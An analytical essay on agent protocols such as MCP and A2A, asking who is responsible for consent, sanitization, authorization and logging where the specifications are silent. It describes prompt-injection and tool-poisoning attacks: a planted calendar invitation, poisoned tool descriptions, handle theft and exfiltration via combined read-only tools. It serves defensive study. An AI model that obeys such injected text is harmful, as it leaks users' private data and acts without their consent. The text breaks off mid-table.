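# Who should be responsible for the safety properties that AI agent protocols leave undefined

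## What agent protocols specify and what they leave to others

An agent protocol is a published standard for how AI agents exchange messages with tools, data sources or other agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next step and other software carries it out. A protocol's specification is the document that sets out what software must do to follow it. Current specifications define the form of messages and some of the authorization. They leave open whether a person has to approve an action, what happens to hostile text inside a message, how far one agent may pass its powers on to another, and who keeps a record. Each of these questions concerns a safety property, a statement that should always hold, such as "no email goes out without the user's consent". When the specification does not guarantee such a property, someone else has to, and it is often unclear who.

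### One task and the parties to it

Suppose a user asks an assistant on a laptop to find a free hour on Thursday and email Dana to propose it. The assistant is the host, the application that runs the model and connects it to outside systems. The host contains the client, a connector that handles the protocol. The client connects to two servers, programs that offer tools to the host, one for the user's calendar and one for the email account.

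Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used of these standards, the client first requests a list of tools from each server. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its inputs. The host gives the model the descriptions along with the user's request. The model selects the calendar tool, the client sends the call, and the calendar server returns Thursday's entries as text, which the host adds to the model's input. The model then writes a call to the email tool, with Dana's address and a short message, and the client sends that too. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a travel assistant that follows much the same route, from the user's app through the model and the client to the server and its tools.

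The Model Context Protocol specification defines the format of the tool list and of tool calls. It leaves open whether the host pauses to show the user an email's contents before sending it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model".

Several parties are involved in this exchange. The client vendor makes the host and the client inside it, so it controls what the user sees. A server author writes the calendar server, and an operator runs it or rolls out the assistant to a company's staff. Most of them build on an SDK, a shared code library whose maintainers can change the behaviour of thousands of products at once. Other firms sell add-ons, such as gateways and scanners, that provide protection the protocol does not. The owner of a safety property is the party among these that others expect to uphold it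 and to answer for it when it fails.

### How a valid message can do harm

Every message in the calendar task can conform to the spec and the result can still be bad. Anyone can send the user a calendar invitation, and an attacker can write in its description field that the assistant should forward the user's latest emails to an outside address. The calendar server returns the entry unchanged. The model reads it in the same stream of text as the user's request and may act on it as though the user had typed it. The client then sends a valid call to the email tool. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a web page, message or tool result as if it were an instruction from its user. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), a security analysis of agent protocols, contrasts it with older injection attacks on databases and web pages. Those attacks exploit a parser with fixed rules,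 so a programmer can neutralise the dangerous characters. Programmers have no comparable list of dangerous sentences for a language model, which responds probabilistically. Tool descriptions can also carry the attack, because the model reads them. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server alongside a trusted one for WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose the user's messages without notice or approval.

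### Four protocols and who governs them

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. Developers now download its main SDKs close to half a billion times a month, according to the July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Since December 2025 the protocol has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the foundation's board handles budgets and admits new projects, while MCP's maintainers still decide what the protocol contains.

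Agent2Agent (A2A) covers how the assistant hands work to another agent, possibly one run by a different company. Each agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, which other agents read to delegate tasks. The caller gets the card, a task number and the states the task passes through, but cannot see the other agent's tools, model or plan (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026 and has the support of more than 150 organizations, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

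The Agent Network Protocol has a similar purpose but relies on the open web for discovery and on decentralized identifiers, which need no central registry, according to VIPS's college reference page *Agent Network Protocol (ANP)*. The protocol is based in a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Its initiator co-chairs that group, as Chang told another W3C group in *Exploring Collaboration Between AI Agent Protocol CG and WebAgents CG*. W3C's page *AI Agent Protocol Community Group* states that hosting the group does not imply endorsement of its activities.

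The Agent Client Protocol links code editors to coding agents, so that an agent can open files, suggest edits and run tests from inside the editor, as JetBrains (2025), a maker of such editors, put it. JetBrains and Zed, another editor company, govern it jointly. They describe the arrangement in Agent Client Protocol's *Governance* as interim and intend to move to an independent foundation. (Its initials, ACP, also belonged to IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which merged into A2A in August 2025.)

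### What MUST, SHOULD and MAY commit anyone to

MCP takes its terms for requirements from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer body that writes many internet standards. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines them. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a valid reason after weighing the full implications. MAY marks an item as entirely optional. According to Zheng and Zhang, permission for an agent to run a tool is only a MAY in the Agent Client Protocol.

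The Model Context Protocol specification gives words such as "must" their defined force only when they are in capital letters. Its sentence that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool" is in lower case, so "must" does not have that force there.

Bradner also restricted MUST to rules that programs need in order to work together and rules that limit behaviour that could cause harm. Because the second use is allowed, the vocabulary does not prevent a spec from covering consent or content safety.

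Still, a MUST binds only those who choose to follow the document. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defined a standard as a description of how to do something, for people who claim to be doing it that way, and disclaimed any attempt to mandate or police its use. The IETF still says that its standards are voluntary and that it does not "control, or even patrol, the Internet". *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (Schiller, 2002) recorded a consensus that the IETF's standard protocols MUST use appropriate strong security mechanisms. That rule binds the people who write IETF standards, because it governs which documents the IETF will publish, but it does not stop a company from installing the software and switching the mechanism off.

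The maintainers of agent protocols can reject a proposed change to the text, but anyone can write an MCP server and put it online without their permission. Pressure to comply has to come from elsewhere, such as a court or a large platform that turns away traffic from those who do not comply.

### Four states of a safety property

A protocol's spec either requires a safety property, recommends it, assigns it to someone outside the spec, or does not mention it.

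MCP requires servers to sanitize their tools' outputs. In the calendar task, that rule makes the calendar server responsible for the hostile invitation. The rule is a MUST, but Zheng and Zhang found that the reference SDK did no sanitizing when they examined it. A requirement alone is therefore weak evidence of coverage, the share of real use in which someone enforces the property.

The requirement for user confirmation is weaker. Clients SHOULD prompt the user before sensitive operations, which presumably include sending an email, and SHOULD log tool use for audit. A vendor with a reason to do neither can still comply with the spec. The NSA observed that many implementations keep no log or record only minimal operational data.

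In A2A, a task can pause in a state which signals that the agent needs further authorization before it continues. The protocol does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone withdraws it. The current draft, which AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes, uses a MUST to require that the agent's implementation, the issuer of the credential or an extension to A2A define the meaning and scope. Because the draft assigns this work to any of the three, the people responsible for each can plausibly assume that another has taken it up.

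The security of bridges is an example of an unmentioned property. A bridge is software that carries content or authority from one protocol or server to another, for instance from the calendar server into a task for somebody else's agent. Zheng and Zhang concluded that no protocol they studied specifies security properties for what bridges do. They cite MCP's first version, from 2024. The current MCP text has one recommendation for proxies that combine several servers, which is to distinguish between tools with the same name, but this does not cover what a bridge may carry across.

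Zheng and Zhang use their own classification, which ranges from properties that a spec mandates, through those it recommends, to those it omits. It has no separate category for properties that a spec assigns to a party. The distinction between assigned and unmentioned properties still seems worth keeping, because only an assigned property comes with at least one party whom a customer or regulator can approach. Both kinds can become gaps, meaning that no party enforces them, either because nobody named an owner or because the named owner does nothing.

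### Why authors leave properties out

The best reason for a protocol to leave a safety property undefined is that nobody can test the property by inspecting the messages. User consent, for example, takes place on a screen inside the host application. An email server receives the same call to send a message to Dana whether or not the user saw the draft. A "user approved" field would not help much, since a careless client could fill it in without showing the user anything. The MCP specification states that the protocol cannot enforce its consent and safety principles "at the protocol level".

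The current page on tools gives more detail on rules that can be tested. It sets six precise constraints on an annotation that copies a tool's inputs into a web header, and a client that uses the web transport MUST reject any tool that breaks them. The page also has a three-word MUST, "sanitize tool outputs", with no test and no way to verify compliance from the messages. Because that rule was included anyway, untestability cannot fully explain why other rules were left out.

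Deployments also differ. A person sits in front of the laptop assistant, but nobody watches a program that tidies calendars overnight, so requiring a click before every action would make that program unworkable. The design principles that Model Context Protocol maintainers cite when they judge proposals favour features that degrade gracefully across clients, servers and models of different sophistication. This is a good objection to one uniform rule, but a weaker one to a rule with stated exceptions, which a spec could contain.

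Adoption is another consideration, because a strict rule means more work for every implementer, and a protocol that few people implement protects few users. The same principles accept a "good enough" design where the correct one would create friction, and treat each addition as close to irreversible. They also advise against adding permanent structure to make up for weaknesses that models will probably outgrow. Whether prompt injection is such a weakness is an open question, and a wrong answer could be harmful because users go without the protection in the meantime. The NSA judges that MCP's spread has already outpaced its security model, and that its "flexible and underspecified design" gave implementers freedom but left safe use ambiguous. The maintainers do sometimes accept friction. In July 2026 they shipped changes that broke existing software, largely so that servers could handle more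 traffic.

### Four questions for any division of duty

These reasons may justify leaving a safety property out of a protocol's specification, but they do not settle who should be responsible for it. Even a division of responsibility that seems complete can fail in several ways. To find the failure, it helps to ask whether a responsible party is named, whether that party can act, whether it benefits from acting, and whether others can check that it acted.

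Finding out who is named as responsible for a safety property is easiest, because it only requires reading the spec and the contracts around it. But the named party may lack the means to ensure that property. MCP makes the server author responsible for sanitizing outputs, but the author of a calendar server doesn't know which model will read an entry or which sentences that model would treat as instructions. Stripping every imperative sentence from calendar entries would make the server useless. The client vendor is better placed to handle consent, because it controls the user interface and can stop a call before it leaves the host.

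It is less clear whether the vendor gains by doing so. Each prompt interrupts the user, and a rival product with fewer prompts will feel smoother. The vendor bears all of that disadvantage, but some of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people, including Dana and anyone else whose messages are in the mailbox.

Checking is difficult when another company's agent does the work. Under A2A, if the assistant delegates the booking to such an agent, it sees the task move from "working" to "completed", but it cannot see which tools that agent called or whether anyone approved their use. If a log exists, the company whose conduct is in question probably holds it.

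## How the Model Context Protocol divides safety duties

The Model Context Protocol specification assigns most of the safety duties it mentions to a named party, but the duties vary in how binding they are and in whether anyone else could notice a breach. The table lists the main duties in the current text. Words in quotation marks are lower-case in the specification and have no defined force.

| Duty | Who has it | Word | Could a test detect a breach? |
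|---|---|---|---|
| Get consent before invoking a tool | Host | "must" | In a lab, by watching the screen |
| Prompt before sensitive operations | Client | SHOULD | In a lab, by watching the screen |
| Get consent before exposing user data to a server | Host | "must" | In a lab, by watching the screen |
| Protect user data with access controls | Nobody | "should" | Not until someone defines adequate controls |
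| Treat tools with caution, as arbitrary code | Nobody | "must" | No |
| Sanitize tool outputs | Server | MUST | No agreed test exists |
| Accept only tokens issued for this server | Server that supports authorization | MUST | Yes, by sending it another server's token |
| Name the target server in each token request | Client that supports authorization | MUST | Yes, by reading the request |
| Log tool use for audit | Client | SHOULD | Only with access to the client's logs |

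### Consent, privacy, tool safety and logs

The overview page of the Model Context Protocol specification groups its security principles under consent, data privacy and tool safety, and every "must" under those headings is in lower case. One consent principle puts the duty on users, who must consent to, and understand, all data access and operations. Users do not implement the protocol, so a vendor whose host never asks them anything has not broken that rule. The sentence about access controls for user data names no responsible party. The clearest duties are the two consent rules for the host.

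A lab can test whether a host asks for consent by connecting it to a dummy email server, requesting an email and checking whether a prompt appears before the server receives the call. The result applies only to the version and settings tested, so it does not cover users who have turned the prompts off. A large customer could still use it to refuse a product that fails. The project's own conformance suite scores official SDKs, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), and an SDK has no approval screen to test. Since July 2026, a standards proposal cannot become final until the suite contains a matching scenario. This requirement should make new rules more precise, but it also favours rules that a program can check.

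The protocol's July revision deprecated the built-in feature for sending log messages from servers to clients. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* directs server developers to use standard error output for local servers, or OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software. The revision also standardized the field names that let a monitoring tool follow a call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls next. Operators who collect these traces can reconstruct what happened, but the protocol still leaves that choice to them.

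### What the protocol cannot enforce

The statement that MCP cannot itself enforce its security principles has been in the specification since the first version, published in November 2024 (Model Context Protocol, 2024). It introduces a list of things that implementors SHOULD do, such as building robust consent flows and documenting security implications. "Implementors" covers everyone who writes MCP software, so SHOULD, the only capitalised keyword in the passage, does not assign these duties specifically to host vendors or server authors.

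A protocol rule can be enforced during an exchange only if the other party can detect a breach in the message and refuse to continue. A server can do this when an access token is missing or wrong, or when a request's headers contradict its body. It cannot tell whether the user consented, because the call looks the same either way. The sentence is therefore accurate about consent and about what a host does with data after receiving it, but it would be wrong as a general statement about security rules.

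The July revision did make one part of consent enforceable through the protocol. A server can ask the user a question during a call, a feature known as elicitation. Earlier versions recommended that servers do so only while handling a request from the client, and the current version requires it. A client can detect and reject a question that arrives when no request is open. Server authors can also use elicitation to ask for confirmation themselves. In the maintainers' example, a server answers a call with the question "Delete 3 files?" and acts only when the client repeats the call with a reply. The server's author still has to trust that the host got that reply from a person.

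The maintainers still place consent with the host in newer work. Under a draft Model Context Protocol extension for file transfers, described in November 2026, the host gets the user's approval before it sends a file. When no user is present, the decision depends on the agent's policy.

### How authorization entered the specification

The specification added authorization after its first version. That version, Model Context Protocol (2024), stated that authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core" and let clients and servers negotiate their own arrangements.

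In March 2025 the maintainers added an authorization framework built on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). OAuth is a standard for giving an application limited access to a user's account without sharing the password. To connect the laptop assistant to a calendar, the user logs in at an authorization server, which issues an access token. The assistant attaches the token to each request, and the calendar server checks it.

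Until the June 2025 revision, the MCP server had to issue tokens and handle logins. A separate authorization server now does both, according to Parecki (2025), an editor of the OAuth 2.1 draft. A calendar server's developer no longer has to build a login system, and a company can use the one it already runs. The same revision required clients to state which server each token is for, to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Without that label, a hostile server that received a token from the assistant might be able to use it at the email server. In November 2025 the maintainers let servers request further permissions step by step (Model Context Protocol, 2025), so that a client need not ask for everything at the start.

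The July 2026 revision added a check against mix-up attacks. Suppose an assistant's client uses a calendar server with a legitimate login service, and another server whose login service an attacker controls. The user starts to log in at the attacker's service, which redirects the browser to the legitimate one. The legitimate service returns a code that the client can exchange for a token. The client treats the code as coming from the attacker's service and sends it there. To prevent this, a client now MUST record which service it started with and compare that with the issuer's name in the reply.

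However, the protocol only recommends (SHOULD) that authorization servers include the name. If a server has not advertised that it sends the name and its reply lacks it, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) tells the client to proceed. In *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, McCaffrey (2026), a core maintainer, credits the check with closing the entire class of mix-up attacks, but this will be true only when all honest authorization servers send the name. The maintainers expect to make sending it a requirement (MUST) in a later version. The next version is due on 30 March 2027.

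Authorization has remained OPTIONAL throughout these revisions, starting with the March 2025 text from Model Context Protocol (2025). A server reached over the web SHOULD follow the authorization chapter if it supports authorization, while a local server SHOULD NOT and reads its credentials from its environment instead. A web server that accepts every caller therefore conforms to MCP. This is reasonable for a server that publishes weather forecasts, which has nobody to keep out, but not for one that reads a mailbox or runs commands. The maintainers could have made authorization a MUST for some servers, depending on what their tools do.

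### What scans of open servers found

*MCP Servers on the Internet*, by Censys, a company that scans the public internet, counts MCP services that respond without credentials. By 28 April 2026, four days after it began collecting data, Censys had found 12,520 such services at 8,758 addresses. All had completed the MCP handshake with its probe, and 11,379 had listed at least one tool. Censys classed 687 as offering control of the underlying system. About 90 advertised a tool with a name such as "run_command".

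The count is good evidence that thousands of operators let anyone read their tool lists. It is weaker evidence of danger, because Censys never invoked a tool. Some servers may require a token to invoke one, and others may do nothing when a tool is invoked. One server that was labelled as a corporate production server and displayed apparent keys was most likely a decoy. The count also excludes servers that rejected the probe, so it cannot be used to calculate what share of servers is open. By 6 May the dataset held more than 21,000 servers, but Censys had only just begun scanning, so the rise does not measure growth in deployment.

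The version figures also don't show how far servers lag behind the specification. Censys found that 89.4% of the services reported the March 2025 version, which it took to be the latest, although two newer versions had appeared. Under the old handshake, a server replied with the version the client asked for if it supported that version. If Censys' probe asked for the March 2025 version, the figure overstates the lag.

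In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two security search engines and confirmed 7,973 live servers by handshake. Of these, 40.55% exposed tools with no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used a fixed token or key. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one let any caller query more than 5,000 records in a company's customer database meant for internal use.

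Servers that had adopted OAuth were often faulty too. Zhou and colleagues fully tested the 119 that allowed it and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. All 119 let unknown clients register automatically, a method the maintainers deprecated in July, so the result may not carry over to servers that register clients another way. Even so, it suggests that a MUST in the authorization chapter is not enough to ensure compliance.

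*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports authentication deficiencies in 380 of 414 servers audited in July 2026, a category that appears to include more than a complete lack of credentials. It also reports that 193 of the 464 servers confirmed in one scan were absent from the next, within three days. Such counts therefore go out of date quickly, and a regulator or customer looking for the owner of an open server may find that the server is gone.

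### What changed hands in July 2026

The July revision removed sessions. A session was a continuing connection with an identifier, and it tied the client to one copy of the server. Operators who wanted to spread requests over many copies had to work around this. Alexander (2026) also argued in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that sessions had never had a stable meaning. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, most desktop applications opened one at launch, and almost no client resumed an old one. A server author could not know whether a session covered one question, one conversation or a whole day's work.

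#### Handles

A server that has to keep information between calls now returns a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. For example, a shopping server returns a basket number, and the model includes it each time it adds an item. Handles are more flexible than sessions, since several agents can share one basket while each keeps its own browser. Handles also appear in chat logs and in prompts to other agents, where outsiders may see them.

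The server author is now responsible for keeping one user's basket separate from another's. Alexander advises authors to check both the handle and the caller's identity on every call. A server without logins can check only the handle, so its author should generate the handle with at least 128 bits of randomness and limit its lifetime. The advice is sound, but Alexander labels all of it non-normative. mcpkit's *SEP-2567 — Handle Stores*, written by independent developers of an MCP library, notes that handles have no conformance suite.

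Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that an attacker can use prompt injection to read a handle out of a conversation or plant one in it. The identity check stops an attacker who copies a handle and uses it from another account, but not one who uses injected text to make the user's own agent misuse the handle, because the identity is then correct.

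A related duty is to verify the state that a server gives the client when the server pauses to ask a question. The client returns this state with the answer so that any copy of the server can continue. In the maintainers' "Delete 3 files?" example, the state is a string that decodes to readable text containing a step number and the names of three files. Nothing in the string would reveal tampering, so if a server trusted it without further checks, a caller could replace the names with those of someone else's files. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri observe in *The New MCP Specification* that the spec warns developers to verify the integrity of these objects but prescribes no method.

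#### Interfaces supplied by servers

MCP Apps, an optional extension, lets a server supply a form or dashboard that the host displays in a sandboxed frame, isolated from the rest of the page. The host vendor maintains the sandbox and can review the templates, which servers declare in advance. The server author must ensure that text from other people does not run as code inside the frame. Zavodchik and colleagues accept that the sandbox prevents a takeover of the whole application, but point out that a compromised frame could still show a fake prompt or send away whatever data it displays.

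According to the maintainers, an action that starts in such a panel goes through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call. This protects the user only as well as the host's existing checks do, so it adds no protection if the host never asks the user for consent.

#### Long-running tasks

With the Tasks extension, a server can answer a slow request with a task handle, which the client uses to check progress later. The maintainers removed the command for listing tasks because a server without sessions could not safely limit the list to the caller's own tasks. Server authors have to tie each task to an identity, as Kale recommends, or anyone who obtains the task's handle may be able to track its progress.

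They also have to limit resource use. Zavodchik and colleagues describe an attacker who starts a resource-intensive job with a single request that takes little effort to send, then disconnects. The server decides which calls become tasks, so its author is well placed to set quotas. An operator can also add limits at a gateway.

#### Stricter login checks

The protocol now specifies more authorization duties, most of which fall on client vendors. Besides the issuer check, a client MUST store its credentials separately for each authorization server and MUST NOT use them at a different one. Vendors previously had more discretion over how clients handled these credentials. A tester can detect breaches of both rules by running a dummy authorization server.

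### Two readings of the same release

Zavodchik and colleagues conclude that server developers and platform operators are increasingly responsible for security decisions that the protocol used to enforce. They wrote before the final release, and they work for Akamai, which sells protection for this kind of traffic. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), published on the blog of the foundation that hosts MCP, gives a calmer account. On Tabata's reading, the six authorization changes introduce no new concepts but make it easier to verify which authority issued a reply or a credential, which matters when one client deals with many servers.

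Tabata writes about authorization and the Akamai researchers mostly about state, so both can be right. Their accounts also overlap, since the Akamai researchers credit the revision with ending the theft of protocol-level session identifiers and stopping servers from sending unsolicited prompts.

Their claim about what the protocol "previously enforced" is overstated, though. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) explains that the old version required a handshake but let implementers decide whether to assign a session identifier. An Agentic AI Foundation article describes the resulting hazard, in which a server author who misjudged what a session meant could let two conversations share state, and instructions from one could influence the other. MCP had never guaranteed that sessions would keep users apart, so server authors were already responsible for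 doing so before the July revision removed that convenient default.

The Akamai researchers also give the update too much credit in places. They say it forces a move to strict OAuth 2.1 and mandates PKCE, which uses a one-time secret to make an intercepted login code useless to a thief. But the November 2025 text (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already required PKCE for clients that supported authorization, and servers can still omit authorization altogether.

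Their case is strongest on handles. Even a post on the Agentic AI Foundation blog describes the place where servers keep the state behind handles as "a security-sensitive store". The maintainers could have required every server that supports authorization to check the caller's identity along with the handle. A tester could easily detect a violation by creating a basket from one account and trying to open it from another. It is hard to see why this check is only advised when rules on the exact comparison of issuer names are mandatory.

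### Whether MCP has any security requirements

Syed (2026) makes a broader criticism in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, writing in June 2026 that the MCP specification includes no normative security requirements. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the IETF. No working group backed it, and it was set to expire on 3 December 2026. It also presents a security scanner that Syed developed.

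As written, the claim is wrong. The version in force that June already contained many capitalised security rules, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) retains them. A server MUST reject tokens issued for other servers and MUST NOT forward a client's token to another service. A client MUST refuse to continue if the authorization server does not support PKCE. One capitalised rule even covers consent, for certain proxy servers between clients and an outside login service.

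A narrower claim would survive. All of these rules presuppose a server that has chosen to support authorization, and no MUST obliges it to.

Some of Syed's proposed rules would fill gaps in MCP. One would require a server that fetches web addresses to check where each address leads when it connects, so that a hostile prompt cannot steer it into a company's internal network. MCP's authorization security page covers this risk for authorization servers that fetch client metadata, but only as a recommendation (a "SHOULD"). Another proposal, that servers refuse tool calls until the opening handshake was complete, became obsolete after eight weeks, when the maintainers abolished the handshake in July.

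## Tool labels and approval prompts left to client vendors

Under MCP, hosts are supposed to get the user's consent before they invoke a tool, but the wording of that rule has no defined force, so client vendors decide which calls need a prompt. Server authors can supply some information for that decision by labelling their tools with what the specification calls annotations. For example, a calendar server's author might mark a search tool as read-only and a deletion tool as destructive, and a host could then run searches without a prompt but ask the user before a deletion. Few of the hosts that researchers have examined use the labels this way.

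### Four labels and their defaults

The labels entered the specification in March 2025. Each is a yes-or-no field that a server author may leave out.

| Label | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing | What a client can do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Warn the user before the call |
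| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, not a closed domain | True | Check the output for hostile text |

In a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the maintainers reviewed the labels and described the defaults as deliberately cautious. A client should assume that an unlabelled tool changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. If clients honour these defaults, unlabelled tools get the strictest treatment, which gives tool authors a reason to label safe ones.

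In the calendar task, the server's developer writes the labels into each tool's definition. The client receives them with the tool list, before any call. When the model picks a tool, the host can hold the call while it checks the label, the user's settings and any information it has about the server. It then shows an approval prompt or sends the call. The open-world label also matters after the call, because a result from outside may contain injected instructions. As a precaution, the host could apply stricter rules for the rest of the session.

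### Labels that a client cannot trust

A malicious server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem during the review of the original proposal. Spahr-Summers thought trustworthy labels would be very useful but asked what a client could do with untrusted ones. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title.

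The maintainers compromised by making every label a hint and leaving each client to decide how much weight to give it. The current Model Context Protocol text adds one firm rule, that clients MUST consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers, but it does not explain what makes a server trusted. A vendor can therefore treat every server a user has installed as trusted, and according to the March review most clients do. This removes most of the rule's protection, because a user has to install a malicious server before it can do any harm, and by then the client already trusts it.

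A false label is dangerous only when it makes a tool look safer than it is. If an untrusted server marks a deletion tool as read-only, the user may see no approval prompt, whereas marking a harmless tool as destructive only adds an unnecessary one. A client could therefore safely accept labels that warn of danger and ignore those that claim safety, but the warnings add almost nothing if the client follows the defaults, which already treat unlabeled tools as dangerous. Hosmer was close to right about untrusted servers. Labels are mainly useful between parties who already have some reason to trust each other, such as when a company runs both the host and its own internal servers.

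Honest developers also make mistakes in tool descriptions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) covers tools whose descriptions do not match their code. It advises clients to vet a tool's metadata before passing it to a model, for instance through consistency checks or lists of approved tools, and to disable a tool that departs from its description. However, a vendor can compare the description with the code only if it can read the code, and it usually cannot when another company runs the server.

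### Two read-only tools in one session

Even accurate labels leave a problem, because each describes only one tool. Suppose the laptop assistant has a tool that searches the user's mailbox and another that fetches web pages. Both developers honestly mark their tools as read-only, since neither tool changes anything. A host that trusts both servers skips the approval prompt for both.

The assistant can leak private messages only if it has both the mailbox tool, which can read them, and the web tool, which can reach any site. A stranger's email can then contain instructions that lead the model to copy part of another message into the address of a page it requests, which gives the text to whoever runs that site. Each call matches its label, and the user sees no prompt.

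The web tool's author would set the open-world label to true. The mailbox tool's author could honestly set it to false, because the tool queries a single mailbox, or to true, because strangers wrote much of the mail. No current label marks a tool as returning private data, so the host cannot detect from the labels that this session combines private messages with a route to the outside.

The March review calls this pattern the "lethal trifecta", Simon Willison's name for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. It cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event with a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. Users routinely mix tools from several servers, so the maintainers treat risk as a property of the session. Only the host sees the whole session, so the client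 vendor is the natural party to be responsible for this risk, even if every server author has labelled everything correctly.

### What the maintainers concluded in March 2026

The review lists four uses for the labels. Hosts can use them to determine when to ask for approval, set different rules for servers that deserve different levels of trust, explain tools to users, and supply information to a policy engine, which is software that applies rules such as "no destructive tools without approval". The maintainers acknowledged that little of this had happened. No MCP client let users filter tools by label or showed the labels in its approval prompts. The closest equivalent in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had switched on.

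According to the review, labels also have limits: they do not help a model resist prompt injection, and they do not enforce anything. A company that needs to guarantee that a tool cannot send data out should use network controls or a sandbox.

#### How many tools have labels

The maintainers kept the labels optional so that authors could start easily, and called the resulting coverage uneven. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, examined 195 running servers from a random sample of the official registry and found that 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no labels. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none, so authors seem to decide once for the whole server. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found labels on a smaller share of tools in another sample, 325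 of 1,856, or about 18%.

A filled-in label does not prove that the tool's author thought about it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) recorded the labels of 98,291 tools on reachable remote servers in July 2026. For 52.8% of the tools, the author had set the destructive label even though the tool was also marked read-only, which makes that label meaningless. Much of this came from one dominant publisher, and the share without it was 26.0%. Authors who used labels did usually distinguish between tools, but only roughly. On the median server with labels, one combination of values covered 79.4% of the tools.

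#### Proposals for more labels

Five formal proposals for new labels or closely related features were open in March 2026. Two were broad and had reached the draft stage. One, on trust and sensitivity, came from GitHub and OpenAI, which had run into gaps while using MCP in production. The other covered governance and user experience. The remaining three were at an earlier stage and each proposed a single label (`unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`).

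Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, set up a group to consider such proposals together. The charter still listed both broad proposals as drafts, added drafts on preflight checks and model preferences, and left the three single labels off the group's initial agenda. The group can only recommend changes. Under the schedule that Model Context Protocol announced in November, a proposal must be final about two and a half months before the release due in March 2027 to be included in it. Later proposals must wait for another release, and the next regular one is in September 2027.

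The trust and sensitivity proposal addresses the mailbox example most directly because its labels cover both a tool and the data it returns. According to a summary in *SEP-1862*, the discussion page for the preflight proposal, a server could label a result as private or sensitive, or flag signs of malicious activity, and these labels would persist through the session. A host that received private mail could then block requests to outside pages until the user agreed. The preflight proposal would let a client query the server about a particular call before making it, which helps when a tool can either read or delete depending on its inputs. But the server's author still supplies the labels in both proposals, so the original objection still applies.

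#### Hint or contract

The maintainers proposed five questions for judging new labels. What would a client do differently because of the label? Is the label useful only if it can be trusted? Could a private metadata field do the same job? Does it help with combinations of tools? Is it a hint or a contract?

A hint can help with a decision even if some servers get it wrong, but a contract has to be true for anyone to rely on it. If a proposal's value depends on the label being true, the maintainers would put it in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime instead. For example, a company might use a read-only label from its own calendar server to spare its staff some approval prompts, and an occasional wrong label would be a nuisance or a small loss. The same company's rule that customer records never leave its network is a contract, so it needs a control that doesn't depend on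 the label.

This is a sensible test for keeping false guarantees out of the label system. It leaves open who is responsible for the guarantees it rejects, because "the runtime" is a part of the software that may involve several companies. Model Context Protocol's security group similarly names interceptors, components that inspect messages in transit, as the main enforcement point for security decisions at run time, but somebody still has to install and configure them.

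### How seven clients handled poisoned descriptions

Client vendors also decide what to do about tool poisoning, the attack used in the WhatsApp demonstration, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model. The four labels do not prevent this, because the model still reads the full description. The attack can work even if the poisoned tool never runs, since its description can cause the model to misuse other tools.

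In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (March 2026), Huang, Huang and colleagues compared seven clients they had tested in November 2025. They connected each client to a malicious server on an isolated machine and made an innocent request, such as adding two numbers. The four attacks were meant to make the assistant read sensitive files, record the user's tool use, produce a deceptive link, and download and run a script. They classed each outcome as safe, partial or unsafe, and the table shows the number of each.

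| Client and version | Model | Safe | Partial | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop 0.14.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
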